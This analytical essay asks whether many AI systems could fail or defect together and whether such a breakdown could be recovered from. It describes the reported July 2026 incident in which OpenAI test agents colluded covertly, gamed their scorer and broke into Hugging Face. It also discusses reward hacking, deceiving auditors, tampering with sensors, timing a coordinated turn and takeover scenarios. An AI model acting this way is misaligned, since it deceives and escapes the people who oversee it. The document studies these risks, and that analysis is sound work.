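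The economist Timur Kuran reached a similar conclusion about revolutions, in which people can see others act and decide whether to follow. In his account, many people hide their dislike of the government, and each has a threshold, the share of the population that must be openly opposed before they will join. In one of his illustrations, one person out of ten protests whatever happens, two join once 20% are protesting, six have thresholds of 30%, 40% and so on up to 80%, and one never joins. Since only 10% are protesting, nobody else joins.

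Then something lowers the threshold of one of the two people at 20% to 10%. This person joins, bringing the total to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20% then joins, the new total of 30% brings in the next, and the protest grows until nine out of ten have joined. A visitor could not have told the two populations apart beforehand, since both had one protester and nine apparently contented citizens. Kuran used this to explain why almost everyone, including many dissidents, failed to foresee the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe.

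Influence-seeking systems that behave well to gain authority are hiding their aims in much the same way. The number of systems misbehaving now would therefore be a poor guide to how many would join a defection. Unlike the global game, however, Kuran's mechanism needs visible early movers, and people can see them too. Operators might stop the process before it reached the next threshold by shutting down the first few defectors within minutes, but they would be less likely to succeed if the systems watched one another much more closely than people watched them.

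### A signal to move, and the risk of moving early

A crisis may also help systems choose the same moment to act. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who cannot communicate can often coordinate on whatever stands out. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without having arranged it, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Later readers of Christiano's essay applied this idea to the crash. Every system would notice a war or a major cyberattack and would expect the others to notice it too.

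But crises happen often. A system waiting for a signal would have to judge whether the others would also act on a particular earthquake, and if it guessed wrong, it would act alone. The clearest signals would probably be events that directly changed the chance of success, such as the attack in the earlier property example that left banks unable to reverse transfers. People can also anticipate such events, and could restrict what automated systems may do during them.

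Another objection is that systems might misjudge when to turn. In a review of *What failure looks like*, niplav thought that systems would be tempted to turn early to gain a first-mover advantage, and that each early turn would make people more likely to respond. The systems would also have to know well in advance that they were going to turn. niplav wondered whether premature attempts would become steadily rarer as systems got more intelligent or would stop abruptly, and did not know of any work on the question.

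If a thousand systems each independently had a 1 in 500 chance per year of defecting too soon, people would see about two attempts a year, and the chance of five years without any would be about 1 in 22,000. Christiano's worry that there might be no warning shots would then be hard to defend, unless people dismissed the attempts as ordinary faults. If the systems were instead copies that always made the same misjudgement, the chance of five years without an attempt would be 99%, and any premature attempt would involve all of them. Similarity would then remove the early warnings, as Hubinger suggested.

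A system might also defect sooner if it feared ending up on the losing side. The example assumes that a loyal system keeps its 10 units even if others take over. If the winners would leave it only 4, the chance of success needed to make defection worthwhile falls from 67% to 48%. A system might then defect because it expected a takeover, even if it did not want one. The same fear could instead lead it to report the others, if people could still stop them and would reward it for the warning.

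### What a joint turn has to explain

Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability condition" for a situation in which people's continued control depends on some combination of successfully restricting what AI systems can do and the systems not choosing to seek power when they have a real chance of getting it. An extreme case would be a single system that could easily take over the world. He thinks people may be able to avoid that case, but mainly by relying on other powerful AI systems to keep each one in check, which leaves people exposed if several systems turn against them. He expects the default path to superintelligent agents to lead to some kind of global vulnerability condition.

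Operators may be vulnerable to their AI systems without the systems ever exploiting it. Carlsmith separates coordinated power-seeking, in which systems work together, from uncoordinated power-seeking, in which they go rogue independently. For example, one company's leading model might go rogue, and another company's model might do the same when people ask it for help, without either model helping the other. Both routes require many systems to be misaligned, unlike a scenario in which a single system goes rogue. The likelihood that many systems are misaligned depends a good deal on how similar they are.

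Anyone who predicts a coordinated turn must then explain why the systems could coordinate and why they would benefit from it. Systems with different aims would have to divide the gains. If sharing cut the value of success from 15 to 11, the chance of success needed to justify the attempt would rise from 67% to 91%, and a share of 10 or less would give a system no reason to take part. A larger coalition is more likely to win but leaves less for each member. Carlsmith also asks why the systems would make a deal with one another instead of with a group of people, who might offer them a secure share of influence without a fight.

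An uncoordinated turn is hard to explain because the systems would have to fail at about the same time. If the failures are spread over several years, people can deal with one before the next begins. A common shock like the one in China in 1916 is one possible explanation for the timing, because it changes every system's incentives at once.

Carlsmith considers systems coordinated even if they merely anticipate each other's behaviour, so a turn like the one in the global game would count as coordinated without any messages between systems. Monitoring communications would not reveal such a turn, but giving systems different incentives or limiting what any one of them could gain might prevent it.

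### Agents that have acted together

Some evidence suggests that simple learning programs can cooperate against the interests of the people they deal with. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three other economists had pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs, and then prices gradually rose again. The programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn this and could learn from being punished, while systems considering a takeover would have no such chance to practice.

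A much larger episode occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity exercises and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

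Unintentional flaws in the exercises made many of the agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended, so the agents worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer into passing them. METR concluded that hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

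An impossible task closely fits the payoff example. Honest work was worth nothing to these agents, so by the earlier formula cheating was worthwhile if it had any chance of success. The same kind of defect affected many agents at once and gave each the same reason to stop doing what its operators wanted.

Participation in the attack also looks like it passed a tipping point. On 11 July one agent found a way into some of Hugging Face's data, and others confirmed it. Participation among agents already active on the message board then rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. METR found that the agents recognized the activity as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their "peers". At least one agent recognized the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

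In Kuran's account, people join when enough others have joined, but here a visible success may have mattered more than how many agents had joined. The two are hard to separate because the board filled up with agents using the method as soon as it worked. The 90% figure covers only agents already using an unauthorized channel, so it does not show how the other tens of thousands would have behaved if they had found the board.

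Some agents went further than the payoff example would predict, joining experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR describes agents that acted as recruiters and put pressure on those with little of their budget left. In most models of collective action, it is hard to get anyone to move first, because first movers bear the risk while everyone shares the benefit. These agents volunteered, which weakens the objection that AI systems would each wait for another to start, at least when the systems are close copies.

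Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reported in a summary under the same title that one internal OpenAI model did most of the work. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents were mostly copies of one model, working on similar tasks. Carlsmith expects copies to share long-term goals more often than different models do, though he notes that even copies could each want power only for themselves. The incident is good evidence that copies of one model can organize quickly without being told to, but much weaker evidence that different models, such as a bank's and an army's, would do the same.

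It also does little to answer Ngo's question about opposition. The agents sometimes got in each other's way, but no rival group of powerful systems had an interest in stopping them. The agents had not been entrusted with authority over essential services. They were being tested and wanted a good score, which is very different from behaving well for years in order to take control later. Greenblatt wrote that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that their efforts to disguise their activity were aimed at the scorer.

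Early on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. The eleven agents that an AI classifier had rated the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by then. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, so the attack did not end in a contest between people and the agents' collective. Losing the coordinators may have crippled the group, but so many other agents also stopped that nobody can tell how much the coordinators mattered.

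The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read about 1,300 very long records. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that no unexplained removal affected its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May or their continued compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, both of which OpenAI has reported. It also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful under other circumstances.

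## When a breakdown becomes impossible to recover from

Hugging Face ended the July 2026 attack by shutting the agents out, which it could do because its staff did not need them for anything. The decision would have been harder for a company whose own agents ran its security and payroll. Christiano's crash happens to a society that depends on AI in this way. That society has passed the point of no recovery, the level of dependence beyond which people could not restore control after a joint failure.

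Suppose a city's water company lets a program run its pumps. The program fails, and nobody left on the staff knows which valves to open or in what order. The company can still switch the program off, but that doesn't restore the water supply. In another city, the engineers still know how to run the system, but the program has changed the passwords on the pump controls and reverses whatever they do by hand.

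The residents of both cities have no water. In one, people have lost the ability to run the pumps, which could happen with ordinary software. In the other, a system is resisting removal, as an influence-seeking system might. *What failure looks like* emphasizes resistance in its account of the aftermath, but Christiano also doubted that unaided people could cope with a crash of brittle machines, which is a concern about lost ability.

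### When repairs outlast the reserve

Lost ability is the easier of the two to model. Suppose a country can go ten days without some essential function before stocks run out and serious harm begins. If the automation failed today, people could have the function running by hand in two days. Delegation makes this slower every year, because experienced staff retire, manuals go out of date and suppliers stop making the old controls. If the restoration time doubles every two years, then after $t$ years it is

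$$R(t) = 2 \cdot 2^{t/2} \text{ days},$$

which passes ten days when $t = 2\log_2 5$, or after about 4.6 years.

After four and a half years, restoration takes 9.5 days, and three months later it takes 10.4. The automation works as well as it did before and probably costs less, so only a real outage or a full rehearsal would reveal the change. A full rehearsal means switching off a service that people rely on.

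The date moves a good deal if the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Years until repairs outlast the reserve |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| The country doubles its reserve to 20 days | 6.6 |
| Firms trim the reserve by 10% a year to save money | 3.6 |
| A crisis halves the reserve | 2.6 |
| One crew has to restore three such functions in turn | 1.5 |

Doubling the reserve keeps a breakdown recoverable for only two more years, because repairs keep getting slower. Correlated failures shorten the recoverable period, as the last row shows. Each function on its own stays recoverable for 4.6 years, but a joint failure of all three becomes too much for the crew after a year and a half. A country that rehearsed one outage at a time could then pass every rehearsal for another three years while being unable to cope with all three at once.

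A late repair is still a repair, so the loss becomes permanent only if the harm destroys the means of repair. Suppose that once the reserve runs out, the repair crew shrinks by a tenth each day as people fall ill or leave to look after their families. However long it continues, the crew can then do only $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ more days of full-crew work. After six years, the job takes a full crew 16 days, and the shrinking crew finishes it around day 19. A 19-day job would take until about day 32, and a 20-day job would never be finished. In the example, the country's repair job grows from 19 days to 20 in less than two months.

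These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured restoration times for a whole country. The doubling is the most doubtful assumption, because practice could stop it. A yearly drill that kept restoration at four days would protect the country from a single failure indefinitely. The shrinking crew also depends on no help coming from outside.

Dependence also makes it easier for a system to resist removal. Today, a system that wanted to stay in place would have to hold the engineers off for more than eight days before the reserve ran out. After four years, when restoration takes eight days, it would have to hold them off for only two. An influence-seeking system would therefore be more likely to succeed even if it never improved, which is part of why its incentives change.

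### Which functions, and which shocks

In 2020, Richard Ngo asked which shocks people could recover from. Based on the model, one approach to this question is to compare how long people can do without each function with how long it would take to restore it.

Payments can continue for months without banks if people trust one another. A dispute closed Ireland's main banks from early May to mid-November 1970. People went on writing cheques, and shopkeepers and publicans who knew their customers accepted them and passed them on. Most people today aren't known at the shops they use, and many carry little cash, so a modern closure would do harm sooner. But financial harm is unusually easy to reverse while the records survive. Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash, and a government can void a transfer if it can enforce the decision. A breakdown that corrupted the ownership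 records and their backups would be much worse than one that stopped payments for a week.

Electricity has almost no reserve. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and a hospital's generators run only as long as its fuel lasts. Repairs can still be fast if people can reach the switches. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged equipment so that operators could not close the circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Manual switches were enough here even though human attackers had tried to obstruct the repair. A utility that had removed its manual switches to save on maintenance would have taken much longer to restore power.

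Logistics lies somewhere in between. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware wiped computers throughout Maersk, the world's largest container shipping line at the time. Staff took bookings over WhatsApp and kept notes on paper. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman, later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that volumes had fallen by only 20%. The malware had destroyed every copy but one of the directory that controls who can use which machine. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired*, the last copy survived by luck, because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline.

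The military is different because the main danger is losing control of it. A country at peace could manage for weeks with its automated weapons switched off. If the weapons still work but don't obey, no repair crew can get near them. Carl Shulman's insistence on armies therefore makes most sense for resistance, where something has to stop people from shutting the AI systems down.

AI systems probably would not need armies to make a breakdown irrecoverable. Control of basic infrastructure could be enough, if regaining it required an outage worse than people would accept. For example, removing a system that runs the grid might mean two weeks without power. A government might reasonably leave it in place, and do so again the following year, when removing it would mean three weeks without power. If people could live through the outage, the systems would need force, or human allies willing to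 use it, to keep control.

The answer to Ngo's question also depends on how many countries fail. Shulman imagined a patchwork in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stay under human control. In a breakdown, Japan could send engineers and spare parts, and the repair crew in the example would stop shrinking. In his own scenario, though, Shulman expected the two kinds of state to coexist without a rescue.

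### Repairing eight million computers by hand

The best recent measurement of repairing many computers at once comes from a failure of ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of those running Windows, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

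CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the machines that had already crashed could not start and so could not download a correction. Somebody usually had to start each one in recovery mode and delete a particular file. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a 48-digit key, and some companies had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed.

Six days after the faulty update, by CrowdStrike's count, more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again. If each repair took 15 minutes, the whole job needed about 2.1 million hours of work, or 44,000 people working eight hours a day for six days. Those people were available because companies still employed technicians for other reasons. If a company had handed that work to AI agents, the agents might have been running on the machines that wouldn't start.

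Repairing the computers did not always restore the operations that depended on them. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals recovered sooner. The software that matched crews to aircraft could not keep up with the backlog of changes, so Delta had working computers and pilots but did not know where all the pilots were. Estimates of recovery time that count only the technical repair will be too short.

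The machines in the CrowdStrike outage did not resist repair, the fault had one known cause, and the repair instructions fit on one page. A failure of learned systems might have none of these advantages. But society recovered from the outage in about a week without any special preparation.

### Whether people can still take over

The model assumes that people get slower at a task after they hand it over. The study that has drawn the most attention concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 procedures done without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced an AI detection aid and some after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 procedures, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers, quoted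 in The Hospitalist, said the rate fell at several centres and among most of the doctors.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so tiredness could explain some of the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the work could generate hypotheses but not settle them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, also treats the finding as a signal from one study, not an established effect.

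A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used an AI aid for colonoscopy and then had it taken away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of the aid. Among less experienced doctors, the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the aid, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among experienced doctors, it barely moved, from 28.3% to 26.7% to 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Some of the less experienced doctors performed few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

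The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the aid is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, which is a reason to think the difference does not come from rival research groups.

A temporary loss of skill would still matter in a sudden failure, because an outage happens while people are used to having help, as in the Polish case. But if the skill returns within weeks, restoration is slow at first and then speeds up, and the doubling in the model would not describe it. Long exposure may not even be harmful. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that detection without AI held steady, a result that an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called reassuring.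 Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, since doctors may improve over three years whatever tools they use.

Losing staff could matter more than losing skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Hospitals have good reason to use such a system. But if a hospital then employed 44% fewer readers, returning to the old method would give each remaining reader nearly 80% more work, even if their skills had not declined, and new readers take years to train.

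Both kinds of loss are avoidable. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. In their view, doctors practise one part of a job less and put their attention elsewhere, which becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to keep up the skills people need when the automation is missing or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with it and without it. Those records would directly measure restoration ability, which hardly any industry does.

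### Noticing that something is wrong

Repairs cannot start until someone realizes they are needed. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even against contradictory evidence, delays that realization while the reserve runs down. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction.

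The main military example is the US Army's Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died in total. In some of these incidents the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the mistaken target. Operators had the authority to refuse, but their training emphasized drills over judgement and they had little practice in refusing. Army guidance also favoured the automatic mode, and the system had a good reputation from the previous Gulf War.

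Putting people firmly in charge does not remove the risk. The US Navy trained the crews of its similar AEGIS system to rely on their own decisions. In 1988, the AEGIS system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed a civilian airliner climbing. The crew, under great stress, mistook it for a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the plane themselves. They put it into a stall. They had less than five minutes to understand and fix the problem, and a flood of alarms made the situation very hard to understand. Kahn and colleagues report concerns that heavy automation had eroded pilots' skills, though they also blame the design of the alarms.

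A slow error can go unnoticed for much longer. Faulty accounting software at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, because officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were stealing than that the software was wrong. Training seems to offer limited protection. In a trial Sánchez describes, doctors who had taken an AI literacy course were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

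These cases concern individual mistakes, and most people would notice a general collapse at once. A delay in noticing is more worrying for a loss of command, because everything would still appear to work. The delay would also hide the early stages of a drift that made the collapse harder to survive.

### When small failures get fixed too well

Christiano's fear that good repairs might leave people without a warning shot has a parallel in forestry. In 1935 the US Forest Service told its crews to put out every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. For decades they put out small fires that would have burned off brush and dead wood, so fuel for larger fires built up in many dry forests.

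Dependence on AI can grow as incidents become rarer, even if the agents are no safer. Suppose a bank has a dozen incidents a year in which a loan agent quietly moves money where it shouldn't. The engineers add a check on every transfer and retrain the agents, and the next year there is one incident. The training may have fixed the agents. They may also still be willing to move the money but be blocked by the check, or have learned what it looks for and be waiting for a chance to avoid it. Because incidents fell, the board doubles the agents' lending limits. The bank is now using the incident count as a proxy for safety, and the people who rely on that count have a strong incentive to lower it.

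The danger depends on how well incremental fixes, such as closer oversight or a changed reward, can correct an AI system's misbehaviour. Writers who compare takeover scenarios call this "hackability". A fix requires people to notice the problem and find a remedy that works. In a slow scenario, the danger is lowest when incremental fixes either always work or never work. If they always work, people can make systems safe by fixing problems as they arise. If they never work, many accidents happen early, while the systems are still weak, and people have a strong reason to stop deploying them.

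The most dangerous case is the intermediate one, where fixes work on weaker systems but fail on more capable ones. Each successful fix solves the immediate problem and makes people more confident, so they deploy more systems and give them more authority. Eventually a fix fails on a system they can't do without. Christiano's worry about missing warnings is in effect a worry about this case, and people who expect fixes to keep working have no reason to share it.

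The hopeful outcome also depends on people heeding the accidents. The Compounding Disasters scenario drops that assumption. Competition is fierce, governments and companies decide badly, and the early failures do serious damage. An AI adviser might mislead a government into ruinous policies, or autonomous weapons might attack cities before anyone destroys the weapons. Each disaster leaves society less able to withstand the next. The AI systems eventually take over while people are still recovering, so they need less ability to succeed.

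In the earlier example, a string of disasters that used up four of the ten days of reserve would bring the point of no recovery forward from 4.6 years to 3.2. Frequent accidents can therefore bring that point closer as well as warn people about it. Which effect is larger depends on how people respond.

The nuclear powers went through many crises after 1945 without using the weapons in war again, but people burned more fossil fuel for decades after scientists raised the alarm. The nuclear danger had a vivid precedent, and anyone who started a war could expect to suffer within hours, whereas the harm from burning fuel arrives slowly and falls mostly on others. AI failures that immediately harm the systems' owners may prompt the caution seen with nuclear weapons. A gradual loss of the ability to work without AI looks more like the climate case, since a firm that saves on staff bears only a small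 part of the risk.

Early readers of Christiano's essay also disagreed about how people would respond to failures. Donald Hobson expected a few major failures to create enough mistrust to slow deployment. niplav thought that plenty of existing systems, especially social institutions, fail regularly without anyone doing much about them. CrowdStrike's customers mostly behaved as niplav would predict, with about 97% of its subscription revenue still being renewed. The company changed how it tests and releases updates, so that particular fault is now much less likely, but customers depend on this one supplier about as much as before.

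The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the fear that an unrecoverable breakdown would come without warning, because the attack was small enough to survive and hard to mistake for an ordinary fault. But it came from systems being tested, so it is weak evidence about whether there would be a warning from systems already entrusted with work.

### How close any sector is

Adoption surveys show that many organizations use AI but far fewer hand authority to it. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Only 23% said they were expanding their use of AI agents anywhere in the organization, and no more than 10% were doing so in any single function, such as finance or supply chains.

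These figures count the organizations that have started using AI, not those that would struggle to stop, so they can't show when a breakdown becomes impossible to recover from. A bank with AI in forty departments may be able to switch it all off within hours, while a small clinic whose receptionist left last year may be unable to get through a morning without its one AI scheduler.

People can also recover from a breakdown without being able to do the work by hand. Long before AI agents, it had become impossible to process a day's card payments with pen and paper or route a day's telephone calls through manual switchboards. People still recover from outages in these systems because engineers understand the software, keep older versions and can install a working copy. The relevant restoration time is how long it takes to get any version running under human control.

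By that standard, no whole sector looks close to the threshold today, though this judgement is based on past incidents, not measurements. Payments and electricity have short reserves and little room for error, but their operators can usually restart or replace the machinery within hours or days. Logistics has more slack, as Maersk's use of paper notes showed. Armed forces keep people in the chain of command, although the Patriot cases show that a person can be present and contribute very little. Some firms have probably passed the threshold for particular functions, but other firms can fill the gap as long as they have not failed too.

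AI could weaken the ability to recover from a breakdown faster than earlier automation did, because it can also take over the repair work. If agents write the software, test it, watch for faults and restore the backups, companies will have less reason to employ people like those who repaired computers by hand after the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024. Retraining even a few people takes time. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. Its task was easier because some sailors still had the skill.

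## Later scenarios that keep, change or drop the sudden ending

A society that could not survive a joint failure of its automated systems might still never have one. The systems might keep working for decades while people's wishes counted for a little less each year. Retellings of Christiano's story since 2019 differ on whether it ends suddenly, and so do his own later versions.

### Two stories from 2021

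In April 2021 Christiano published "Another (outer) alignment failure story". "Outer" refers to a badly chosen objective. He made the technical problem somewhat harder and society somewhat more competent than he expected, but the story still ends badly.

AI systems run factories, investment funds and military procurement. People can no longer tell whether a factory design or a battle plan is good, so they judge the systems by results. Some early systems cheat. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything there looks fine.

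People fix each problem by checking more thoroughly. They penalize the adviser if an investment later turns out to be a fraud, and they add satellite monitoring of the city. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually notice, so life stays safe and mostly pleasant. AI systems build and maintain a growing share of the cameras, communication links and audits. People train watchdog systems to look for hidden dangers, but a watchdog trained to be sceptical always reports a danger, so people stop listening.

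Eventually AI systems tamper with or destroy the sensors that detect problems, seize the data centres, and replace the incoming data with false data that always looks good. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report. The seizure is quick, but experts aren't surprised, because they had run out of ways to improve the sensors long before.

This is a kind of correlated defection, but it blurs the line between proxy optimizers and influence-seeking systems. These systems are optimizing for a good record throughout. Honest work is the safest way to get one until they can control the record itself. After that, they have as much incentive to disempower people as a system with a secret aim. So proxy optimizers can defect once they are able to take control of the measure.

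One reader asked why all the AI systems seemed to be on the same side. Christiano answered that they weren't, and that they competed constantly in ordinary ways, like the marketing systems of rival burger chains. But he thought many of them would score well in a world where people were deceived, so they would tend to bring one about. He had no strong view on whether they would have to coordinate explicitly. Another reader asked why an inspector system wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano thought the plan would rest on technology that people couldn't follow even with the suspicious parts pointed out, and acknowledged that this was more pessimistic than he usually was.

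He also suggested a variation in which a system cares only about the data that goes into its own training. It would then need to seize only its own computers, and the takeover could happen piece by piece and probably sooner. He thought a messier family of stories was also likely, in which AI systems commit fraud and theft everywhere and the mechanisms for correcting them collapse along with much of civilization, but he did not write one.

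Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had published his "Production Web" scenario a few days earlier. In it, companies automate their management and then trade mostly with other automated companies. Their systems aim to maximize output, a much cruder objective than making the world look good to people. Owners and customers benefit, the companies gain influence over regulators, and firms that keep people in charge lose business.

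The factories gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, without any system malfunctioning or changing its behaviour on a particular day. People lose control over years, and by the time they agree that the companies must stop, the factories are too well defended and too important to everyday life to shut down. Critch wanted to draw attention to the process itself, since restraining one company would only let another take its place.

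He also described a faster version, the "Flash Economy", in which several systems become superintelligent within months. They divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors to avoid fighting one another. People become richer in the first year, but by the second they can no longer resist.

### Sorting the scenarios

Later in 2021, Sam Clarke and Samuel Dylan Martin compared seven takeover scenarios, including these. They counted a scenario as a takeover if AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards end up making the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables were enough to tell the scenarios apart.

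| Scenario | Sudden jump in AI capabilities? | Who takes over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One system | Outer or inner |
| Flash Economy | Yes | Several systems | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | No | Many systems | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | No | Many systems | Outer |
| Production Web | No | Many systems | Outer |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | No | Many systems | Inner |
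| Soft takeoff leading to a decisive strategic advantage | No | One system | Outer or inner |

"Brain in a box" is the older picture in which a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In Daniel Kokotajlo's "soft takeoff" scenario, many AI systems are already at work throughout the economy when one of them buys more computing power, improves itself faster than its rivals and eventually defeats them all.

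The speed variable describes how quickly AI systems improve, not how quickly people lose control, so Part II counts as a slow scenario even though it ends in a crash.

Among the slow scenarios with many systems, only Part II has a crash set off by a crisis, and Clarke and Martin attribute it to inner misalignment. They argue that a system with a flawed but recognizable objective has to keep the world looking good by some measure while it takes control, which demands great sophistication. A system with an unrelated aim only has to prevent people from taking control back, so it can act earlier, especially if other systems have similar aims or cooperate well. They also thought the crisis was unnecessary, because sufficiently capable systems could take over without one.

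For the outer-misaligned scenarios, they compared the objective to a window through which the system sees the world. The wider the window, the harder it is to harm people without the harm showing. In Part I the window is so wide that they gave perhaps an even chance that AI systems would leave some people alone. In Christiano's 2021 story it is narrower, so systems can seize control earlier and people are unlikely to be left in charge of anything. In the Production Web, nobody tries to measure human approval at all.

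A sudden ending does not require inner misalignment, although the scheme can suggest that it does. In Christiano's 2021 story, the misalignment is outer, but the systems still seize their sensors by force, as Clarke and Martin noted in a follow-up. A single superintelligence can also take over suddenly with either kind of misalignment.

The table has no separate row for correlated breakdown. All seven scenarios, including Part I, involve capable systems that pursue goals. Clarke and Martin mentioned that systems without coherent large-scale goals might instead produce disorganized breakdowns or tamper with their own reward. They deferred the question of whether systems that cannot plan could cause an existential catastrophe.

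They also reported a survey of AI safety and governance researchers by Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett. Respondents assumed, for the survey, that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and divided the probability among several explanations. On average they gave 18% to Part I of Christiano's essay, 16% to Part II and 16% to a single superintelligence. War and misuse together got 26%, and everything else got 25%. Some of the "other" scenarios respondents described were variations on the named ones.

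The survey drew 75 replies from 135 invitations, and its authors stressed how much respondents disagreed and how unsure most of them were. The gap of two percentage points between the gradual ending and the crash is therefore no reason to favour either. The percentages also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, since respondents had to assume one. A respondent who gave weight to Part II might have been thinking of a cascade of malfunctions or a coordinated revolt, because the essay describes both.

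### How Christiano's explanation changed

In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano compared misaligned AI systems to bad employees, except that there might be 100 billion of them and only 10 billion people. If people wanted to take the work back, they would have nobody else to give it to, and the systems could stop them.

Christiano did not expect a dramatic confrontation by default. He imagined a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and cannot discover what is going on or whom to hold responsible. Such a loss of control has no obvious beginning. He expected it because he doubted that people would push back very hard. If they did, he thought the result would look more like an outbreak of violence. Whether the ending is sudden would then depend partly on how hard people push back, since a society that never tests its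 control may not lose it on any particular day.

The interview also explains why small failures might disappear before a large one. Suppose an employer reviews an AI system every week and discovers that it has faked its figures. The employer starts judging the system by how its work looks a month later, which stops that kind of fraud, and responds to each later problem by lengthening the review period again. The remaining failures are those that take longer, or are more elaborate, than any the employer has seen. Christiano thought many people in such a world would worry about a correlated failure but would not know what to ask for, because avoiding it might mean giving up a great deal of useful AI.

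He described two aims that could lead AI systems to turn against humans together. Systems might want good data to reach the computers that train them, and together they could corrupt that data permanently. Or they might behave well only to protect an arbitrary aim, as in the earlier paperclip example. In the second case, he expected many systems to defect at once in a cascade. He called this route "radically more speculative" and also more catastrophic, but thought both would have much the same outcome.

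Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a more concrete version in 2022. A company called Magma trains one model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks and rewards it according to human judgements. Because those judgements are sometimes wrong, Alex gets a higher reward by telling people what they want to hear than by always being honest. Magma then runs many copies of Alex as researchers. Their discoveries come so quickly that people soon cannot follow or control what the copies are doing.

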